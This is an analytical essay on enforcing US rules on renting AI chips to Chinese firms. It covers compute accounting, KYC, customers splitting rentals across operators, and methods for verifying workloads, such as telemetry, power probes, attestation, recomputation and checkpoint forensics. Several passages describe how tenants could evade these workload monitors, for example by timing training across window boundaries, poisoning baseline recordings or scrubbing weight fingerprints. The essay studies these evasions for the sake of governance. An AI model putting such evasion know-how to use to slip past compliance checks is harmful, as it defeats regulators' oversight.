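$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

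Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds. For 750 H100s at 40 percent utilization, the total is

$$(9.895 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \times 750 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{23}$$

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The rental could therefore train a model with 70 billion weights on about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, but only a fiftieth of what Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At this rate, the tenant would need about four years to match the Llama figure.

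Adapting an existing model takes far less compute. Training the same 70-billion-weight model on another 10 billion tokens would take about $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or four hours on these chips. A tenant who can download a capable model may therefore need much less than a full training run, so a modest total in the operator's report doesn't mean the work was unimportant.

Utilization is the least certain number in the formula, because the operator knows it rented out 540,000 chip-hours but might not know how hard the chips worked. Avellar and Grunewald would let the operator assume a default value or estimate one from power consumption. At 20 percent utilization, the total would be $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and at 60 percent it would be $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. The operator also has to know which kind of arithmetic the tenant used, since an H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers.

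Auditors would compare the operator's totals with the hours it billed. This would catch careless accounting, but not chips the operator lent out off the books. Auditors could also check the totals against the site's capacity. A data center with 2,000 H100s has 1.44 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the logs account for only 900,000, the auditor could ask whether chips were idle for the other 540,000 and compare the answer with the electricity bill.

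Section 744.24 sets its threshold by the computing power available at one time, so FLOP, which counts total operations, is also the wrong unit for enforcing it. To help enforce the rule, a report would have to include the largest number of chips each customer had at once, which the operator could get from the same logs.

### One customer, three operators

Now suppose one Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators.

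| | Each operator sees | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 500 | 1,500 |
| Aggregate TPP | 7,916,000 | 23,748,000 |
| Share of the 12,000,000 threshold | 66% | 198% |
| FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilization | $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

Each operator could do thorough KYC checks, pass an audit and truthfully report that the customer was well below the threshold. Nobody would see that the customer's total across all the operators was almost twice the threshold.

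This may not break the rule. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the rule counts separate data centers together only if they work as a unified whole. Data centers run by three unrelated operators probably don't meet that test just because they share a customer. The answer is less clear if the customer connects the three clusters itself and spreads one job across them. That would lose some efficiency, because connections between cities are slower than the network inside a cluster, but the customer could avoid that loss by running a separate job at each site.

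To detect splitting, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that operators share information, as US banks do under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. That arrangement is voluntary and gives banks some protection from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering. If the three operators shared information this way, they could add up the customer's rentals, and BIS could decide whether the total deserved attention.

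Sharing records would work only if all three operators knew who the customer was. If the customer used a different subsidiary for each rental, the operators would have to trace all three to the same parent before they could add up its rentals. If it used three front companies with no visible connection, the shared records would still show three small customers. Operators that share records therefore still need good KYC, which sharing makes more valuable.

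Disclosing customer contracts would also harm the operators. A competitor could use a neocloud's list of customers, with the size and end date of each contract, to prepare offers to them. Operators that could see one another's contracts might also find it easier to keep prices high, which could break competition law. Customers would lose some privacy too, since a sudden increase in rented chips can reveal a new product months before its launch.

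Many of these drawbacks would disappear if operators reported to BIS or a neutral clearinghouse instead of to each other. Each report would need only an identifier for the customer's ultimate parent, the TPP rented and the dates. The clearinghouse would add up the figures and contact the operators only if a total crossed the threshold. Replacing the names with codes would offer limited protection, because anyone who knew the coding method could run it on a list of likely companies and look for matches. The clearinghouse would therefore hold a sensitive database, and a Malaysian operator might not want it kept in Washington.

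A cheaper first step would be to require each covered customer to sign a declaration of what it rents elsewhere. A customer could lie, but a false declaration would give BIS something specific to investigate.

### What bank KYC suggests

US banks have had to identify the owners of their business customers since 2018. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of it, and one person who has significant control (Holland & Knight, *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026). If five partners each own 20 percent, the bank has to identify only the person in control. A similar cutoff for companies that rent chips would make it easy for a group of Chinese investors to avoid being identified.

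Bank KYC checks are also designed to identify people, whereas the chip rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered and whom the computing is for. An operator that copied the banks' form would learn who owns the start-up in Singapore, but not that its main client is in Beijing.

Public registers may not fill the gaps. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that writes the banks' rule, was supposed to collect ownership information directly from companies. A March 2025 rule exempted US companies and US persons from reporting it, according to PubK's *FinCEN Rule Dramatically Limits Scope of BOI Requirements* (2025). A tenant could therefore rent chips through a Delaware company whose owners are not listed in any federal register.

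On 17 November 2026, a day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, FinCEN proposed making a February exemption permanent. Banks would no longer have to collect the same ownership information each time an existing customer opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because asking again adds little and annoys customers. The exemption is sensible for a company whose owners haven't changed, but for a tenant renting chips, it would make more sense to repeat the check when the rental grows sharply or the declared use changes, whether or not the tenant opens a new account.

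Nobody can count the laundering that banks miss, so it is hard to measure how much crime bank KYC prevents. Large failures still happen. TD Bank had been subject to these rules for years when it pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy charges over money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Banks also have advantages that neoclouds lack, including regular visits from government examiners and another bank at the other end of most transfers. Cloud KYC is unlikely to work better than bank KYC in its first few years.

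### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department had already proposed a KYC rule in January 2024 that would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. BIS presented it mainly as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud infrastructure.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program based on its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). It would also have had to certify the program to the Commerce Department every year. Providers that failed to set one up could have faced civil or criminal penalties, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

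The proposed rules would also have required providers to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign person training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* points out that providers would have had to judge whether a customer might be training such a model. That would be difficult for a provider that knows the size of an order but can't see the customer's code.

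The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule cover different companies. The proposal would have covered a US provider renting chips in Texas to a Chinese company, but apparently not a Malaysian neocloud that doesn't resell an American service. Section 744.24 has roughly the opposite coverage. Together, the proposal and the rule would leave fewer gaps than either alone.

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and the department doesn't appear to have adopted or formally withdrawn it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal was based on two executive orders, one from the end of President Trump's first term and one from President Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order, the source of the AI reporting duty, in January 2025. The department could still finish the part on customer identification, but providers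 don't have to follow it in the meantime.

### Operators' objections

The most common complaint is about the amount of work. Slack, Duffy and colleagues call the 2024 proposal "potentially burdensome" in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, and say it defines cloud services broadly enough to include companies that look up internet domain names. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm represents technology companies, made a similar argument about the affiliates rule in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025). He warned that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records" when they should be competing on AI. A senior vice president at Exiger replied that the industry had seen the rule coming and that it provided needed clarity. Exiger sells software for this kind of screening, so it had an interest in the outcome.

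A size limit would answer much of this objection. Few customers rent hundreds of H100s, and an operator signing a contract worth millions of dollars can afford to investigate the customer. But the limit could miss some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, which Avellar and Grunewald point out may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

Privacy is another concern. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, accept that operators often can't verify what a customer does with its chips. Cloud companies sell privacy, and some offer confidential computing. But the operator already knows how many chips each customer ordered, so it can identify large customers without looking at their code or data. This is a good answer to the privacy concern for KYC and for audits that use billing records,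 but it doesn't address the loss of privacy from pooling those records across operators.

Operators can also object that they are being held responsible for people they have no dealings with. WilmerHale notes that the November rule requires checks on "more attenuated customers", such as a company in China that receives a model from a permitted tenant. BIS can reply that a supplier needs a license only if it has knowledge of the restricted use, so an operator that asked sensible questions and got convincing lies should be in a fairly strong position. That is less reassuring for an operator whose tenant openly refuses to name its clients, perhaps because of confidentiality agreements. The operator's supplier would then have a red flag to resolve before shipping more chips, even if all those clients were in Singapore.

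## Verifying what rented chips compute

A tenant can conceal which company it works for, but its job must run on the operator's chips, where it draws power and moves data. A training job also produces a finished model. This evidence could help when customer records are not enough, especially with the recommender exclusion in the November 2026 rule. A tenant that claims the exclusion promises to run only a recommender system, and the operator cannot easily check that it does.

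*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers several ways to check a computation, including power-supply sensors, certificates that hardware issues for a workload, and rerunning part of the work. These methods are probably further from everyday use than the two end-use checks that Avellar and Grunewald consider feasible within about a year. The end-use checks rely on business records and don't examine the computation.

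### Telemetry

Telemetry means the readings a machine reports about its own operation, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. An operator could use it to check a tenant's declared use in four steps:

1. Run jobs of known types on similar chips and record the readings.
2. Fit a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which type of job.
3. Record the tenant's chips in short stretches, called windows, and let the classifier label each one.
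4. Compare the labels with the declared use, and question the tenant if they differ.

Training is recognizable partly because it takes more computation than inference (running a finished model). Inference needs only a forward pass, which runs data through the model's weights once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as just processing it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

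Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier distinguished AI training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy, using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs can report once a second without slowing down. On undisguised jobs, it was more than 99 percent accurate even for a GPU model left out of the data used to build it.

The classifier mislabeled about 3 percent of other work as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, a chip that did nothing but inference would produce about 88 false labels a day:

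$$2{,}880 \times 0.0306 \approx 88$$

An operator would therefore have to look at hours of readings before questioning a customer. Even that might not be enough, because most of the errors could come from a few unusual jobs that the classifier gets wrong all day.

Rahman and Tajdari also acted as a tenant hiding its training, using 20 families of disguise over five rounds. The classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises it had no examples of, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. Against evaders who had that knowledge, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. One such evasion was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each.

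Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. That is encouraging for export controls, since a rental large enough to matter involves hundreds of chips. But the largest tests used eight GPUs in one server, so they don't show how well a tenant could hide training on a whole cluster.

Telemetry is most trustworthy when the operator is honest and only the tenant is trying to cheat. An operator that controls the software can make up readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. To rule this out, BIS would need readings that the chip signs and the operator's software can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari treat that protection as a requirement still to be met.

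Network traffic could provide similar evidence, but mostly to the operator. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates over the data center's internal network. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can't see this traffic, and the connections they can see carry only modest, intermittent transfers such as datasets and saved models.

Even a correct label of "training" or "inference" leaves most of the legal question unanswered. Recommender systems also have to be trained, so the label "training" does not separate exempt work from restricted work. The label "inference" does not make a rental acceptable either, because a Chinese company that uses 800 H100s only to run a chatbot is still over the rule's threshold.

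### Sensors the operator doesn't control

A verifier that doesn't trust the operator's readings can measure the electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen in its training data. Training's weight-update step was especially easy to recognize because it briefly lowers power draw.

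The researchers then tried four ways of disguising the training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier still caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them. The fourth updated only a small set of added weights and surrounded these updates with inference. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to detect the dip.

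*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reverses the approach. The verifier first records the work that the operator has declared, then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. This requires no examples of forbidden work, and a tenant hiding other work has to imitate the declared job rather than just avoid looking like training. The method seems well suited to the recommender exclusion because, in its report to BIS, the supplier already declares what will run.

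| Study | Signal | Hardware | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings, once a second | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |

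Kimpson's figures look best, but they come from the narrowest test. All the AI work came from one small model with 168 million weights, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat the detector. The declared work was idling and language-model inference, so it is unclear how well the method would perform if the declared work were a recommender system whose load changes with every sale or software update.

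The recording of declared work is also a weak point, because the verifier uses it to set the alarm threshold. The recording contains 340 five-second windows of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to it, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised fewer alarms on declared work than before. A test with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of that. An operator who can add 90 seconds of training to the recording could therefore hide the other kind without anyone noticing.

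Scaling up either method would mean putting probes on many GPUs and protecting them from tampering. A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper, but it would combine every tenant's power use in one reading. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and notes that a load of this size is not enough to identify the site as an AI data center. At that rate, the 758 H100s that just exceed the rule's threshold would draw about three-quarters of a megawatt. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for building-level power but tests it on modeled data rather than measurements from a real site.

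### Attesting the code

Confidential computing, which keeps a tenant's program and data in protected memory, can also produce evidence of which program ran:

1. A reviewer examines the program and records its hash, a short number calculated from the program's contents that changes if anyone alters them.
2. When the program starts, the server's processor calculates the hash of the software it is loading into protected memory.
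3. The processor signs this hash together with a fresh random number, and the GPU signs a report on its own identity and firmware.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hash with the reviewed one. The tenant can withhold the key to its data until this check succeeds.

A matching hash is much more specific than a label such as "training". But a general-purpose training program reads its data and settings from separate files, so the same program could train a shoe recommender one week and a chatbot the next. To distinguish the two runs, the signed report would have to include hashes of those files, and the program would have to refuse any code that arrived later. Somebody would also have to read the files, because a hash can show that the tenant used a particular dataset without showing what it contains.

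The slowdown was modest in Nvidia's own tests, so the trust it needs is the bigger obstacle. As with proof of a chip's identity, the evidence is only as reliable as the protection of the keys. Here a tenant and an operator could work together to defeat that protection, since they have physical control of the server and a shared interest in a false report.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A tenant with 1,000 chips could attest a recommender system on 600 of them and train a language model on the rest, so BIS would need the operator's allocation logs too. And operators can't yet combine attestation evidence with a Fleet Intelligence report on the same server.

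### Recomputing part of a training run

Computers can repeat a calculation, so a verifier can check a training record by doing some of the work again:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the training data.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of each saved copy as training proceeds, which stops it from rewriting the record later.
3. After training, the verifier picks some intervals at random.
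4. It loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

If a training run has 1,000 intervals, repeating 20 of them takes about 2 percent of the original computing power. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, a verifier who picks 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one of those. If the developer falsified only one, perhaps to hide a short period of training on forbidden data, the chance is 2 percent.

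The comparison is difficult because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order and they round each result, so two runs of the same computation can diverge even when the developer is honest. The verifier can tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require software that fixes the order of every operation. It may also need the same type of chip that the developer used.

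A successful check shows that the recorded training leads from one saved copy of the model to the next, but it can't show that the tenant recorded everything. If a tenant rented 540,000 chip-hours and its record accounts for 400,000, the remaining 140,000 could have gone to failed experiments or to a second model. The record is therefore most useful when compared with an independent count of how much computing the tenant received.

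### What customers would have to reveal

Telemetry requires customers to disclose the least. The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study contain no weights, training data or program code. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used such physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A probe meant to protect BIS from a dishonest operator could therefore be used to steal a customer's model.

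Recording less detail would reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256. A sealed device on site could reduce the risk further by classifying the signal itself and sending out only the label.

Recomputation is the most intrusive of these checks because the verifier needs the weights and the training data. Developers might accept it inside a sealed machine at their own site, but probably not if they had to send their model to the US government or to a neocloud that also serves their competitors. Confidential computing is a reasonable compromise if the verifier needs only hashes, but much of the privacy is lost once someone has to examine the data behind a hash.

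### Checkpoint forensics

One method examines weights that a developer has already published, so it needs no cooperation from the operator or the tenant. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, released such an analysis on 12 November 2026. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and he calls the method checkpoint forensics.

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the software most developers use, splits the job among many threads on the GPU. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first thread's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 threads share the job, and into positions 1, 41 and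 81 if only 40 do.

The number of threads depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 processing units for Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwell, with 2,048 threads on each unit. That makes 270,336 threads on Hopper and 303,104 or 311,296 on Blackwell, so the same sequence is arranged differently on each. Training overwrites most of the numbers, but some remain, such as the weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

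DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that matched the surviving numbers, then tested the matches on weights he had kept out of the search. He then repeated the initialization on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that another 16 rows were highly correlated and that training had partly changed the other 8. An H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while a B300 failed to do so.

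In all, DePue matched six models from four Chinese companies to Blackwell chips.

| Developer | Model | Matching Nvidia chips | Tested on a physical Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | Yes, a B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | Yes, a GB200 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax | M3 | B200 or B300 | No |
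| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | No |

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the results matched the disclosures every time. On its own, a perfect score on 24 models is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. The exact match of hundreds of rows is stronger evidence, because it could not plausibly happen by chance.

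An AMD chip is the main alternative explanation. DePue showed that an MI300X with at least half of its 304 processing units switched off can produce the same arrangements. For V4-Flash, he found 377 surviving values that would differ between the two makers' chips. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't run that test on the other five models, but a developer would have little reason to disable half of an expensive chip.

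DePue's results have little independent confirmation so far. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had checked the results. As of 14 November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, and the public code lacked data for V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper on tracing a model's origins, supports the general idea that random starting values leave lasting traces but does not test DePue's claims about chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the four companies in the reports it reviewed.

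### What the fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint identifies the type of chip that created the starting values. The developer probably used the same type for training, since moving to other hardware would take extra effort, but the weights don't prove that it did. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so the six models don't come from six separate training runs.

DePue's estimates of how many chips each developer used are much less certain than his matches. He estimates that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell GPUs for six to eight weeks, within a wider range of 250 to 4,500 GPUs. Even the low end of 250 would exceed the November rule's threshold if the GPUs were B300s, but not if they were B200s.

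The fingerprint does not depend on where the chip was. In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand. The fingerprints of V4-Flash and K3 are consistent with both statements, and would be equally consistent if the two locations were swapped.

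Legality depends heavily on where the chips were. Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia would have needed an export license, and nobody has reported one for these companies, according to DePue's report. A rental in Thailand before 19 November 2026 may have been lawful, unless the operator had bought the chips for the Chinese tenant. Checkpoint forensics is therefore good evidence that a developer had access to a restricted type of chip, but it can't distinguish smuggling from renting.

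For Hopper chips, the fingerprint can't show that the type was restricted at the time, because the H100 and the H800, a version Nvidia designed for China, leave the same pattern.

A missing Blackwell fingerprint is weak evidence that a developer didn't use Blackwell chips. Soha reports that the newest Tencent model in the survey still matched Hopper, although Tencent had rented B200s abroad. Developers can also remove the traces, such as by overwriting unused weights before publication. The US official had expected DeepSeek to do something similar, and DePue found no usable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The method can't be used on models whose weights stay private.

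Within those limits, it provides information that is often not public. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 percent of the models it studied.

### Who receives the model

Checkpoint forensics links a known developer to a type of chip, while the other checks link known chips to a type of job, a program or a training record. None of them traces the finished model to the company that ordered it.

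In the earlier example, a Singapore start-up trains a model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for a company in Beijing. The chips could attest every line of code, and BIS could recompute enough of the run to be certain how the start-up made the model, but this evidence would not show who the model was for. It would be the same if the customer were a bank in Jakarta or if the start-up planned to keep the model. The start-up can deliver the model by file transfer months after the rental ends.

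The training program could encrypt the finished weights so that only a named recipient could open them. That would tie the model to a key, but BIS would still have to find out who held it, which is again a KYC problem. The holder could also decrypt the weights and pass them on.

Records of the computation would be more useful if the model later became public. If the Beijing company published the weights unchanged, BIS could match their hash to the one in the training record. Further training would change the hash, but some of the original random numbers might survive, as K3's apparently did in K3.1-Pro. An attested record of the seed could then link the published model to a particular rental in Malaysia. If the company kept the weights on its own servers, BIS would have no weights to compare with the records.
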